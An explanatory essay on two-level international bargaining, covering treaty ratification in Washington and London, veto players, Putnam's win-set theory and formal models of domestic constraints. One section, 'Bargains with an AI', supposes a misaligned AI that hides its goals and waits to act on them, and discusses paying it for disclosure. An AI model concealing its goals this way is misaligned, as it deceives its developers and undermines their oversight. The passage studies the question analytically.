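# Two-level bargaining and domestic veto players, from treaties to deals with an AI

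## How an agreement is negotiated, approved and carried out

In two-level bargaining, a leader has to satisfy both the other side at the table and the people at home whose approval the deal needs. Most international agreements work this way. Envoys agree on a text with foreign governments, and then a legislature, and sometimes a court or the voters, can reject it. The political scientist Robert Putnam developed a theory of such bargaining in the 1980s, and many researchers have since studied when rejection at home is likely and whether the threat of it helps or hurts the negotiator. More recently, some AI safety researchers have proposed deals between people and AI systems, which raise the same problem of approval.

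The High Seas Treaty illustrates the stages of treaty-making. Formally the agreement on Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction, it covers the waters outside every country's 200-mile zone, about two-thirds of the world's ocean. It lets states create protected areas in those waters, and requires them to assess the environmental impact of their activities there and share the benefits of marine genetic resources (material from sea organisms that might, for example, yield a drug). Over a hundred governments have signed it, but it has made no progress in the US Senate.

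### Negotiation and signature

Governments talked for nearly two decades before they adopted the text of the High Seas Treaty on 19 June 2023, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*. During negotiation, the other governments are the main obstacle. The usual rule for an international conference lets two-thirds of the states present and voting adopt a text, under article 9 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The High Seas negotiators adopted theirs by consensus, which gave a determined objector more leverage than a vote would have.

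Negotiators already have the audience at home in mind when they draft. The most contentious matter in these talks was whether marine genetic resources should count as the "common heritage" of humanity, a principle that developing countries wanted and richer ones resisted. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, reported to President Biden that the United States had prevented the principle from being applied to genetic resources. His letter appears in the printed file that senators received, the U.S. Senate's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2024). But Congress's own research staff, the Congressional Research Service (2026), told members in *The Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction (BBNJ) Agreement* that the agreement "adopted" the common heritage principle and that they might take an interest in this. Both accounts can be right, since a treaty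 can endorse a principle in general without applying it to genetic resources. A senator looking for a reason to vote no, however, would quote the second.

The United States signed the High Seas Treaty on 20 September 2023, the first day it could, and the treaty received 145 signatures in all. Signature binds a state to a treaty only if the negotiators agreed that it should. Otherwise, article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires only that the signatory not act to defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it has made clear that it does not intend to join. A head of government can stop an agreement at this stage by declining to sign it, or by signing it and then not submitting it for approval. Biden took fifteen months to send the High Seas Treaty to the Senate.

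### Approval in Washington

In law, "ratification" is the act by which a state tells the other states that it consents to be bound by an agreement. Political scientists use the word for any domestic decision, formal or informal, that an agreement needs before the government can endorse it or carry it out. They call the legal act "formal ratification".

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. With all 100 present, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can defeat it. With 90 present, it needs 60. The National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* explains that the Senate approves a "resolution of ratification", after which the president, rather than the Senate, may ratify the treaty.

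The Senate decides nearly every other question about a treaty by simple majority, including whether to attach reservations, according to the chapter on treaties in *Riddick's Senate Procedure*, its manual of precedents. A reservation is a condition that a state attaches to its consent, limiting or interpreting its obligations. (American practice has separate names for conditions that change an obligation, statements that interpret one and statements of policy, but "reservation" is often used for all of them.) So 51 senators can attach a condition to a treaty that needs 67 votes for approval, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting the condition. The other side must then decide whether to accept the change. In 1795 the Senate consented to the Jay Treaty with Britain on condition that the two countries suspend an article restricting American trade with the British West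 Indies, and Britain accepted this without objection, as Mulligan (2023) recounts in *International Law and Agreements*. Under the Vienna rules, a state that stays silent for twelve months is generally taken to have accepted a reservation. If a few states have made a deal that only makes sense when applied in full, all of them must accept the reservation.

Senators can stop a treaty by not acting on it, so they seldom need the 34 votes to defeat it. The High Seas Treaty went to the Committee on Foreign Relations in December 2024, and as of 20 January 2026 the Senate had taken no action on it. Unlike bills, treaties stay before the Senate from one Congress to the next, with no deadline, until it acts or sends them back. Some of the old treaties it has sent back dated from as early as 1910. The Law of the Sea Convention, the parent agreement of the High Seas Treaty, has been before the Senate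 since October 1994. A second briefing from the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes committee hearings on it in three later Congresses. It also reports that, because of the delay, the United States is an observer without a vote in the body that governs seabed mining and cannot obtain one of its mining contracts.

A US president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs by making an executive agreement, which is also a binding international agreement. Mulligan cites an estimate that more than 90% of US international agreements take this form. Congress authorizes some of them through ordinary legislation, which needs a majority in both houses rather than two-thirds of the Senate. The North American Free Trade Agreement was approved this way. Others rest on an earlier treaty, and a few rest only on the president's own constitutional powers, as did the 1973 agreement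 that ended US participation in the Vietnam War. No court has settled which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties. Executive agreements are faster to make but may be legally weaker. If Congress opposes an agreement that rests only on the president's powers, and the president's authority over its subject is unclear, nobody knows whether the courts would give effect to it.

### Approval in London

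In a parliamentary system the government normally holds office because it commands a majority in the legislature, so those who negotiate an agreement lead the majority that could reject it. British procedure reflects this. Under the UK Parliament's *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, ministers put a treaty before both houses for 21 sitting days and may then ratify it, unless either house has resolved that they should not. Ministers can override an objection from the House of Lords by publishing their reasons. An objection from the elected House of Commons only starts another 21 days, according to the UK Parliament's guide *Treaty*, though the Commons can object again. Because neither house has to vote in favour, a treaty can be ratified if Parliament does nothing, whereas inaction by the US Senate blocks one. In a March 2026 Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Treaty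 Scrutiny in Westminster*, a member of the committee that examines treaties called Parliament's role "very weak".

Parliament has more say when a treaty requires a change in British law, because ministers then need an Act. They had one for the High Seas Treaty by February 2026, but the environment department, Defra, explained in *From commitment to action* (2026) that Britain could not ratify until further regulations were in place, including changes to the licensing of activities at sea. Britain ratified the treaty in July, as Lagan (2026) reported in *UK ratifies high seas protection treaty*.

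The treaty of May 2025, which would hand the Chagos Islands to Mauritius while Britain keeps the military base on Diego Garcia under a 99-year lease, also needed an Act. By April 2026 the bill had run out of time in the Lords. The Spectator Australia's *This isn't the end of the Chagos debacle* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the deal, identified a second missing condition, the consent of the United States. The United States has no vote in the British procedure, but it uses the base, and a British government spokesperson had said of the Americans, "we will not proceed without their support" (ARY News, *Britain has not paused Chagos Island deal ratification after US criticism*).

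### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis supplied the standard term "veto player", defined in the 1995 article *Decision Making in Political Systems* as a person or body whose agreement is required to change the status quo. Some veto players get their position from a constitution, like the US president, House and Senate, and others from party politics, like the parties in a coalition government, any of which can bring the government down. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) counts the United States among countries with many veto players and the United Kingdom among those with one. The Chagos bill suggests that the British count is an approximation, at least when parliamentary time is short.

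Tsebelis argues that change gets harder as the number of veto players grows, as their preferences move apart, and as each becomes more united internally. He doesn't call this good or bad. People will want a system that can move quickly if they dislike the status quo, and one that can't if they like it. Similarly, the rule that lets a Senate block a bad treaty also lets it block a good one.

Legislatures are the most familiar bodies with a formal veto over agreements. Constitutional courts have one in some countries, and so do electorates where the law requires a referendum. In a union such as the European Union, some agreements need the approval of every member state. Many more groups have no vote but can still make an agreement fail by withholding cooperation. A ministry can fail to write the regulations, companies that collect genetic samples at sea can neglect to report them, and a trade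 union can call a strike. These groups are not veto players in Tsebelis's sense, because the law can change without them, but they control whether anything happens afterwards. That may be why Blinken took care to tell the president that all interested agencies and departments supported the High Seas Treaty.

### Entry into force, laws and money

A state completes formal ratification of a treaty among many countries by depositing a document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. Palau was the first to do this for the High Seas Treaty, in January 2024. Unless negotiators choose another rule, a treaty takes effect only once all the negotiating states have consented, so any of them can block it. The High Seas Treaty's negotiators instead required sixty ratifications and a wait of 120 days. Morocco and Sierra Leone brought the total above sixty on 19 September 2025, as Mishra (2025) reported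 in *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold*, and the treaty entered into force on 17 January 2026. It had 100 parties by September 2026, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). The Senate's inaction kept the United States out but didn't prevent the treaty from taking effect for other states, whereas either side can block a two-party deal by refusing it.

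The government then has to carry out the treaty. Lawyers call a treaty provision "self-executing" if American courts can apply it directly, without a new statute. Blinken told the president that only one provision of the High Seas Treaty is self-executing, a duty to keep certain information confidential. Existing statutes would cover most of the rest, but the administration expected to ask Congress for a new law governing what private parties do with genetic resources, and for money in the annual budget for the country's contributions. The House of Representatives does not vote on treaties, but it would have to approve both the law and the money. Agencies would also have to write regulations.

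### Blocking an agreement and undoing it

A refusal has very different effects before and after an agreement takes effect. If the Senate rejects a treaty, or never votes on it, the United States owes the other parties almost nothing and they owe it nothing under the treaty. They have lost time. Suppose instead that the Senate consents to the High Seas Treaty, the president ratifies it, and the House then strikes the contributions from the budget. The obligation stands. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention rules out domestic law as a justification for failing to perform, so the United States would be in breach, and its partners might already have done their part. (A government can also leave a treaty lawfully, if the terms allow it or the other parties agree.)

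Undoing an agreement can take far fewer people than approving it did. A treaty may need the votes of 67 senators, but a bare majority in one chamber can withhold the money to carry it out. Having many veto players protects a promise once Congress has written it into permanent law, because they must all agree to repeal it. It puts a promise at risk when the money must be appropriated every year, because the funding lapses unless they all agree to renew it.

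States sometimes agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. A state can generally end provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to join. A state that has carried out its obligations in the meantime bears the risk that the treaty is never approved.

### Bargains with an AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not endorse. Developers cannot reliably detect such goals or train them out, so some researchers have proposed bargaining with these systems in addition to using the usual safeguards. They reason that a capable misaligned AI could hide its goals and wait for a chance to act on them, but that this might well fail. A smaller gain that it could trust people to deliver might serve its goals better, and it could offer something valuable in return, starting with the truth about its goals. For example, a company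 might promise to spend a fixed sum on ends the AI chooses if the AI discloses that it has unintended goals and helps researchers study them.

Treaty law does not cover such a deal, since the Vienna Convention applies only to treaties between states. To keep its word, the company would still depend on its directors, perhaps a regulator, and perhaps a legislature that could forbid the payment. The AI would disclose first and could not take the disclosure back, while the payment might fall due years later, under different managers and laws. The AI would have given up nothing if the directors refused the deal at the outset, but if a legislature banned the payment after the disclosure, the developers would keep what they had learned and the AI would receive nothing.

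## Putnam's theory of bargaining at two levels

In July 1978 the leaders of the G7, seven large industrial democracies, met in Bonn to look for a way out of the slump that followed the first oil shock. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, used their meeting to introduce the idea of a two-level game, because neither diplomacy nor domestic politics alone seemed to explain what happened there.

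### The Bonn summit

The American government wanted Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to help weaker ones grow. The Germans and Japanese answered that prudent managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts, and the Germans complained about how much oil Americans imported. Congress, meanwhile, was blocking President Carter's energy programme.

In the closing declaration of the G7 (1978), Germany, Japan and the United States each promised something the others had asked for. Germany promised to propose to its legislature, by the end of August, extra measures worth up to 1 percent of national product, about 13 billion marks. Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, promised growth about 1.5 percentage points above the previous year's. Carter promised to raise American oil prices to the world level by the end of 1980, and to have measures in place that would save about 2.5 million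 barrels of imported oil a day by 1985.

The leaders chose their words for audiences at home. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting*, Fukuda did not want Japan's growth target of 7 percent in the text because people in Japan would criticize a declaration that singled their country out. He said the others could quote him on the 7 percent. When Carter proposed stating an increase of 1.5 points instead, Fukuda objected that people would add it to the previous year's 5.4 percent and get almost the same number, but he then accepted the proposal.

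Putnam argues that each leader could make his promise only because a powerful minority in his own government already wanted the policy. In Germany the Chancellor's Office, the Economics Ministry and the trade unions favoured a stimulus, while the Finance Ministry, the central bank and the junior coalition party opposed it. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately wanted the stimulus but pretended to be reluctant to the end. In Japan the trade ministry and its business allies used American pressure as an argument against the Finance Ministry. Carter's economic officials wanted a tougher energy policy but his political aides didn't, and American negotiators sometimes invited foreign governments to press the United States harder. On this account, each minority had been losing the argument at home and needed foreign pressure to win, but that pressure could not have overcome the opposition without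 the minority's support.

Heeney (1988), in *Canadian Foreign Policy and the Seven Power Summits*, judged Bonn to be more a convergence of policies than real coordination, and Putnam admits that it is hard to establish what the governments would have done without the summit. The best evidence that the summit mattered is the American promise. Congress had blocked the decontrol of oil prices under three presidents. In April 1979 Carter decided to lift the controls gradually by executive action, with prices to reach the world level by October 1981, about nine months later than promised. People on both sides of the argument inside the administration agreed that the Bonn pledge had been instrumental. But oil was also getting scarcer and more expensive, as the G7 (1979) leaders complained at their next summit, so the pledge may not have been Carter's only reason for decontrol.

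### The win-set

Putnam splits a negotiation into two stages. At Level I, negotiators bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents (whoever must approve the deal at home, formally or not) decide whether to ratify it. Ratification can fail without a vote, as when a government agrees to austerity with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) but the unions refuse to cooperate. Heldt and Mello, in *Two-Level Games in Foreign Policy Analysis*, count public approval ratings as another informal kind of ratification.

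The stages overlap in practice. Negotiators consult at home before they start and drop ideas they expect to be rejected there. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured trading arms for hostages, but their talks collapsed as soon as the public heard of them.

Constituents can only vote yes or no. Both sides must approve the same text, so an amendment counts as a rejection unless the other side accepts it. Reservations to treaties are a partial exception. A side's win-set is the set of all possible agreements that its constituents would approve in such a vote, and a deal has to be in both sides' win-sets.

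Putnam represents bargaining between two countries with opposed interests as a line. Suppose we score each deal from 0 to 100 by how well the home country does. Ratifiers at home accept 40 or more, and ratifiers in the other country accept anything up to 70. Deals between 40 and 70 can pass in both countries. If the negotiators split the difference, they settle on 55.

Now suppose the home country changes its rules to require a larger majority, which raises its minimum to 60. Only deals from 60 to 70 are left, and splitting the difference gives 65, ten points more than before. If this gain encourages the home country to require unanimity, its minimum rises to 75. That is above the maximum of 70, so the negotiators deadlock, even though the people who would have approved 55 under the old rules still prefer it to no deal.

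The ten-point gain is an example of the Schelling conjecture, the claim that a negotiator who is constrained at home gets better terms abroad. American negotiators relied on it in the 1970s, when they warned Panama that a new canal treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. The tactic is risky because the home country doesn't know that the other side's limit is 70. If it guesses 80, it may think a minimum of 75 will get it better terms, when that minimum would actually rule out a deal.

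### Involuntary defection

Much of the theory of international cooperation concerns cheating. A government makes a promise, the other side does its part, and the government then finds that it would do better by breaking its word. Putnam calls this voluntary defection. In involuntary defection, the negotiator wants to keep the promise but cannot, because the deal failed to win approval at home. After the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, Congress refused to abolish the "American Selling Price", a customs rule that American negotiators had agreed to give up.

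Involuntary defection requires uncertainty about where the win-sets end. If both negotiators knew, neither would pursue a deal that would fail ratification. In the numerical example, the home negotiator might believe that the Senate's minimum is 40, sign a deal at 50, and then discover that the minimum is 60.

Negotiators are often wrong about such things, especially about the other side. At Bonn they usually misjudged each other's domestic politics, and most of the American officials didn't understand the game Schmidt was playing. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell an involuntary defection from a deliberate one. The other government sees only a broken promise and a leader who blames the legislature. A leader who regrets a deal can say the same thing, or lobby for it half-heartedly and let it lose. A reputation for honesty may restrain leaders from trying this, but Putnam leaves open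 how far a country's reputation carries over to its negotiators, or theirs to the country.

The leaders at Bonn seem to have worried more that a partner would be unable to keep its promises than that it would choose to break them. They built in no safeguards against a partner that failed to perform. Germany and Japan passed their measures more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, so he could have kept the benefit and broken his promise. The others kept asking whether he could get his energy policy through at all. According to the transcript at The American Presidency Project, Carter told reporters afterwards that each leader had been careful "not to promise things which we could not subsequently deliver".

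Doubt about ratification also hurts a negotiator, because the other side will ask for more to make up for the risk. If a deal is worth 10 to the other side but has only a 60 percent chance of approval, its expected value is 6. The other side may even pretend to have doubts so that it can ask for more. A negotiator therefore wants to convey that this deal will certainly pass, but that a deal slightly worse for their own side would probably fail. Putnam calls such a win-set "kinky". Carter, for example, sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn before the summit and later discussed his political problems with Schmidt in private. He persuaded Schmidt that Americans would not accept immediate decontrol of oil prices but would accept it by 1981.

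### What makes a win-set large or small

Ratifiers compare a deal only with the no-agreement outcome, which is what happens if they reject it. Lynn Martin, a member of Congress who disliked parts of the 1986 tax reform, voted for it because "the choice is between this bill and the death of tax reform". When people would lose little without an agreement, they can be choosy and the win-set is small. When they would lose a lot, they will accept worse terms, and a home country that insisted on 40 might take 25. Putnam therefore expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements than small trading nations, and to get better terms in those they do make.

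Requiring more votes for ratification narrows the range of deals that can pass. Suppose 100 senators each have a minimum score at which they would accept a deal, and these minimums run evenly from 1 to 100. A deal must score at least 51 to win the 51 votes needed for a simple majority, and at least 67 to win the 67 votes needed under a two-thirds rule.

Political customs at home can have similar effects. A leader with a disciplined party can expect it to back a wide range of deals, which weakens the leader's bargaining position. In the House-Senate talks over the 1986 tax bill, the House negotiator controlled his delegation more firmly, and the result was closer to what the Senate wanted. By the same reasoning, an envoy from a secure dictatorship can hardly claim that public opinion rules out a concession. Some deals also need approval at more than two levels. A change to the European Community's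 farm policy required every member government to agree, and each had to satisfy its own coalition and farmers.

The size of the win-set also depends on who takes part. People who stand to lose a lot from a deal will turn up to fight it, while those who would each gain a little may not bother to support it. Publicity tends to shrink the win-set by bringing in groups who are less worried about failing to reach an agreement, which is one reason diplomats like secrecy. Both sides in the Panama Canal talks seem to have lost flexibility as the issue became a popular cause.

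Negotiators can try to change their own win-set, but they have mixed feelings about doing so because a larger one makes approval at home easier and bargaining abroad harder. A leader who denounces foreign trade practices looks resolute abroad but may then be unable to sell a compromise at home. Preparing the public for concessions makes a compromise easier to sell but may make the leader look less resolute to the other side.

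A negotiator who wants to enlarge the win-set can use side payments, which are favours to domestic opponents in return for their support. Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators during the fight over the Panama Canal Treaty. Putnam judges a side payment by the votes it changes, whatever its value to the country. A small trade concession might win over an undecided senator, while a large one achieves nothing if it benefits a senator who already favours free trade. Since each negotiator needs the other to succeed at home, they have reason to help each other find people who can be won over, and to make each other look good.

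### When a divided public approves more deals

Domestic disagreement does not always shrink the win-set. Its effect depends on what people disagree about.

In what Putnam calls a homogeneous conflict, people at home all want more of the same thing and differ only over how much to risk for it. In arms control, a typical case, hawks and doves may quarrel about whether to hold out for better terms, but hardly anyone objects that the other side is giving up too many weapons. In such conflicts, which the 0-to-100 line describes well, hawks make agreement harder.

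In a heterogeneous conflict, groups within a country want different things. Bankers may think a stimulus goes too far and unions that it does not go far enough, so the negotiator can't please everyone by negotiating a larger one. But each government may have allies in the other's country, as the Americans did among German trade unionists in 1978.

Putnam gives an example with two possible deals, A and B, either of which would need a simple majority. The public splits into three groups:

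| Share of the public | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A | No agreement | B |
| 45% | B | No agreement | A |
| 10% | B | A | No agreement |

If the negotiator brings home A, the 45 percent who like it best vote yes, and so do the 10 percent who would rather have A than nothing, so it passes with 55 percent. B would also pass with 55 percent, with votes from the other 45 percent and the same 10 percent, so both deals are in the win-set.

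In a more united country, 90 percent might rank A first, no agreement second and B last, while the other 10 percent still rank B first, A second and no agreement last. A would pass unanimously, and B would get 10 percent of the vote. A foreign government that will accept only B could therefore make a deal with the divided country but not with the united one.

Binding instructions can therefore do harm. In the divided country, a straight vote between the two deals would favour B by 55 to 45. If the public ordered its negotiator to insist on B, and the foreign government would accept only A, the talks would fail even though A would have passed.

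The example assumes that 10 percent of the public prefer any deal to none, and that a simple majority can approve a deal. Without that 10 percent, the public would split evenly and neither deal would have a majority. Under the two-thirds rule of the US Senate, 55 percent is not enough, so the divided country would approve nothing and the united one would still approve A. Division of this kind therefore does little to help an American treaty, though it might help an executive agreement that Congress can authorize by ordinary majorities.

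### Linking issues and pressing from abroad

Most negotiations cover several issues, and the groups that care most about an issue usually hold the most extreme views on it. In the Law of the Sea talks, the US Defense Department cared most about shipping lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. If each department had set the American position on its own issue, other countries would almost certainly have been unable to ratify the resulting package. The negotiator has to trade one issue against another, and can look for packages that satisfy enough people on both sides.

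Some of these trades create options that domestic politics alone could not. Suppose a majority of Americans oppose higher oil prices, but some of them would accept higher prices in return for more jobs in export industries. Congress can't offer that exchange, because the jobs depend on faster growth in Germany and Japan. A president who obtains the growth abroad can then win the vote at home without changing anyone's mind about oil or jobs. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage and treats it as a large part of what happened at Bonn.

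Foreign pressure can also change what people want, which Putnam calls reverberation. Some Germans came to support the stimulus in 1978 because respected outsiders had endorsed it, including the cautious Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central bankers. During talks with Italy in 1977, the IMF's negotiator went directly to the unions and left-wing parties and reshaped the proposal to stress investment and recovery, while keeping the short-term demands. The Communists supported the new version at first, but their support collapsed after the party quarrelled internally.

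Foreign pressure can also backfire, and is more likely to when it comes from an adversary. Putnam thinks backlash is rarer than persuasion because foreigners refrain from applying pressure when they expect a backlash. If so, the cases we observe are a poor guide to what pressure would have done where governments decided against it.

### The negotiator's own interests

Leaders have their own aims, though the theory has so far treated the negotiator as an honest broker who wants whatever the constituents will approve. They may want the popularity that comes with a successful summit or, like Schmidt, may use a foreign deal to get a policy they could not otherwise pass at home. Italian conservatives used the IMF this way in the 1970s and let it take the blame for austerity they wanted anyway.

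A leader can also refuse to sign a deal that would pass. In the example with a range of 40 to 70, if the home country's leader personally insists on at least 65, the range shrinks to 65 to 70. The leader is in effect one more veto player. Putnam thinks this veto often decides the outcome, as when Woodrow Wilson refused the reservations that might have got the Versailles Treaty through the Senate.

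Leaders also have supporters to protect. A trade agreement might help California's technology firms and hurt Pennsylvania's steelworkers. A president whom the steelworkers would never vote for loses little support by signing it, while one who depends on them may lose too much to sign, even if Congress would approve.

Sometimes the public wants a deal more than the leader does. During the Vietnam War, many Americans were more eager for a negotiated peace than President Nixon's administration was. In such cases the other side gains leverage, because it knows the leader will lose political support by walking away.

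### Framework or theory

Putnam concedes in the article that "metaphors are not theories", and critics have pressed the point. A theory should rule something out, but analysts often infer the limits of a win-set from the vote itself, placing a treaty inside if it passed and outside if it failed. No result could then prove the concept wrong. (Putnam makes a similar complaint about earlier scholars who explained foreign policy by the "strength" of the state.) To avoid this circular reasoning, a researcher has to estimate the win-set before the vote, using the voting rule and either head counts or polls.

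Several of the theory's claims can be tested. If the theory is right, for example, governments should aim trade concessions and threats at undecided groups in the other country. Putnam says the frequency of such targeting would be a crucial test against theories that treat each state as a single actor. The claims about foreign pressure are much less specific. Pressure can enlarge or shrink a win-set, and apart from the remark about allies and adversaries, the article gives little basis for predicting which.

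In *Analysis of International Negotiations*, Nemiña and Zelicovich examined Argentina's dealings with the World Trade Organization and the IMF. They argue that Putnam's framework can be too schematic for studying particular negotiations and that some of its assumptions do not match reality. A model of bargaining between two countries is a poor fit for a trade round with well over a hundred governments.

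Roesch, in *The Six-Party Talks*, finds Putnam's account of ratification underdeveloped, because the people whose approval a government needs vary from place to place and change over time. Roesch studies American and North Korean policy on the North's nuclear programme between 1994 and 2008, and attributes the fate of several agreements to changes in who those people were or what they would accept. The gap is serious for anyone who wants to know whether a promise will last, because Putnam's win-set covers only what is acceptable at the moment of approval, and a deal that takes years to carry out has to stay acceptable to whoever is in office later.

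*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), edited by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, provided early evidence that the framework is useful. It collects eleven studies on subjects including nuclear disarmament, human rights and trade. The political scientist Duncan Snidal, in a comment for the publisher, wrote that the cases show many agreements can be understood only through the interaction of domestic and international politics. The cases also make it hard to dismiss Bonn as an exception. But such studies are better at showing that a mechanism exists than at showing how often it operates or how much a domestic veto helps the negotiator. Measuring how much a veto helps requires a model that specifies in advance what each player wants and knows, and Putnam expected such models to be difficult to build.

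## Formal models of whether a domestic veto helps or hurts a negotiator

Since the early 1990s political scientists have built models to test the Schelling conjecture that domestic constraints help a negotiator get better terms. The models reach different results, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what the other side knows, whose interests the ratifier shares and what happens after a refusal.

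### Schelling's argument

The economist Thomas Schelling had the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of a book on game theory. He then saw constant examples of it during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations, according to his short retrospective, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explains it with the sale of a house.

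The buyer would pay up to $20,000 for the house, and the seller knows it. If the buyer insists on paying only $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe the buyer. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would gain the buyer $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so the buyer would rather walk away. Once the seller sees the bet, the seller has to choose between selling at $16,000 and not selling at all.

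Schelling applies the same reasoning to Congress. If the president's negotiators are free to get the best deal they can, their partners may believe the Americans would rather concede than end the talks. If a law fixes the American position, and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change it, the partners can see that the position is firm.

In this example, Congress does not vote on the deal. Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that Schelling's constraint is a law, which is inanimate. Putnam and most later researchers applied the argument to a legislature that votes on a finished agreement, and a legislature can have its own aims and be hard to predict.

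Schelling noted a limit to the tactic. The seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet therefore works only if the seller can't easily reach the third party. Similarly, a president gains little from pointing to a hostile Senate if foreign governments can easily win over senators.

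Both sides can also use the tactic at once. If the buyer mails a binding offer of $16,000 while the seller's binding demand for $19,000 is already in the mail, they have no sale. Schelling thought that negotiators who feared such a stalemate might agree to keep their talks secret, because a leader can't stake a public reputation on terms the public never sees.

### When nobody knows what the ratifier will accept

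A small example shows how much a veto's effect depends on information. Suppose two countries are dividing a pie worth 1. The foreign side makes a single offer of a share *s* to the home country, keeping 1 − *s* for itself. A ratifier at home then votes yes or no. The smallest share the ratifier will accept is equally likely to be any value between 0.2 and 0.8. The home negotiator would accept any share, so without a ratifier the foreign side would offer almost nothing.

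If the foreign side knows the minimum the ratifier will accept, it offers exactly that, and the ratifier always approves. The home country gets 0.5 on average, which is the full benefit expected from a veto under the Schelling conjecture.

If the foreign side does not know the minimum, an offer of *s* passes with probability (*s* − 0.2)/0.6. The foreign side's average result is its own share multiplied by that probability:

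(1 − *s*) × (*s* − 0.2)/0.6

A higher offer is more likely to pass but leaves less for the foreign side. An offer of 0.5 passes half the time and yields the foreign side 0.25 on average. An offer of 0.7 passes five times in six and also yields 0.25. The foreign side's best offer is 0.6, which passes two times in three and yields about 0.27. One deal in three then fails, although a higher offer would have passed each time and left both sides better off.

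If the foreign side also loses 0.4 when a deal fails, perhaps because a crisis gets worse, its expected payoff from offering 0.6 falls from 0.27 to about 0.13, because that offer fails one time in three. An offer of 0.8 always passes and yields 0.2, and no other offer does better.

| What the foreign side knows and risks | Best offer | Deals that fail | Foreign side's average result | Home's average share |
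|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the minimum | The minimum | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Does not know it | 0.6 | One in three | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Does not know it, and failure costs 0.4 | 0.8 | None | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The home country does best when the foreign side is uncertain and afraid of failure. The ratifier may prefer uncertainty too. A ratifier with a minimum of 0.3 gets only 0.3 if the foreign side knows this, but 0.6 or 0.8 if it doesn't. Such a ratifier has a reason to exaggerate its minimum to pollsters and visiting diplomats, which makes it hard for a ratifier who really needs 0.7 to be believed.

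Whether the home negotiator knows the ratifier's minimum matters a great deal in real talks, though not in the example. Iida (1993) distinguished two kinds of ignorance in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, one of the earliest formal versions of Putnam's theory. When only the foreign side is uncertain, a domestic constraint may or may not strengthen the negotiator, but it does not endanger ratification. A negotiator who knows that 0.6 will fail can refuse to sign, so the talks may stall but the legislature never rejects a signed deal. When the home negotiator is also uncertain, ratification can fail, as in Putnam's cases of involuntary defection. Iida found that even then the constrained negotiator may do better on average than an unconstrained one, just as the home country in the example averages 0.4 despite losing a third of its deals.

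Iida's ratifier does little except vote yes or no. Humphreys describes a second model, which Iida published in 1996, with several ratifiers who each require a different minimum share for their country. Because these minimums lie along one line, ratification depends on what the median ratifier will accept. The ratifiers mostly vote sincerely, approving any deal that meets their minimum rather than holding out for a better one.

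### How hawkish the legislature can be

In the example, the foreign side can always meet the ratifier's minimum. In *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, Milner and Rosendorff (1997) modelled an executive who bargains with a foreign country over trade barriers and needs the legislature's approval for the result. In their model, a hawkish legislature may ask for too much. The wider the gap between executive and legislature, the more protection the agreement contains. The executive can use the legislature to extract concessions from the foreign country only if the legislature is not too hawkish.

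Elections make matters worse for the executive, who has to negotiate without knowing exactly what the legislature will want. In this version of the model, a wider gap between their preferences makes ratification more likely to fail, makes the expected agreement more protectionist and reduces the executive's influence abroad. These results contradict the Schelling conjecture.

Milner and Rosendorff's predictions depend partly on how they assume the negotiators settle. They used the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, objected that we should expect real negotiators to compromise in ways that this solution, as Milner and Rosendorff applied it, rules out. The objection concerns the terms negotiators reach and does not affect the simpler point that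 an executive who can't predict the legislature may sign a deal that fails.

If a veto can help, a negotiator might want to create one. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, modelled a negotiator who can choose whether to give an agent at home a veto over the deal. The negotiator withholds the veto if the foreign country is unsure what the negotiator wants and the agent's preferences are too far from the negotiator's. Mo found that a surprisingly wide range of agents would still receive a veto, since this rules out only those with extreme preferences.

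Giving a hawk a veto is attractive partly because it makes a negotiator's claim that a bad deal is unacceptable more believable. Any negotiator can make that claim, but one who is desperate for a deal would be reluctant to let a hawk block it. The result assumes that the negotiator can choose whether to grant the veto, but a US president who makes a treaty cannot decide whether the Senate votes on it.

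### When both sides face a veto

Most early models constrained only one negotiator. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, let both face ratifiers. If one negotiator's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the more constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither had a constraint, and the other gets a worse one. For example, if two unconstrained negotiators would split a pie evenly, but the home ratifiers insist on 0.7 of it and the foreign ratifiers on 0.2, any deal that both sides ratify gives the home country at least 0.7. The advantage comes from having the tighter constraint, so a veto that the other side can match may not help. If each country's ratifiers insist on 0.6, no division will satisfy both.

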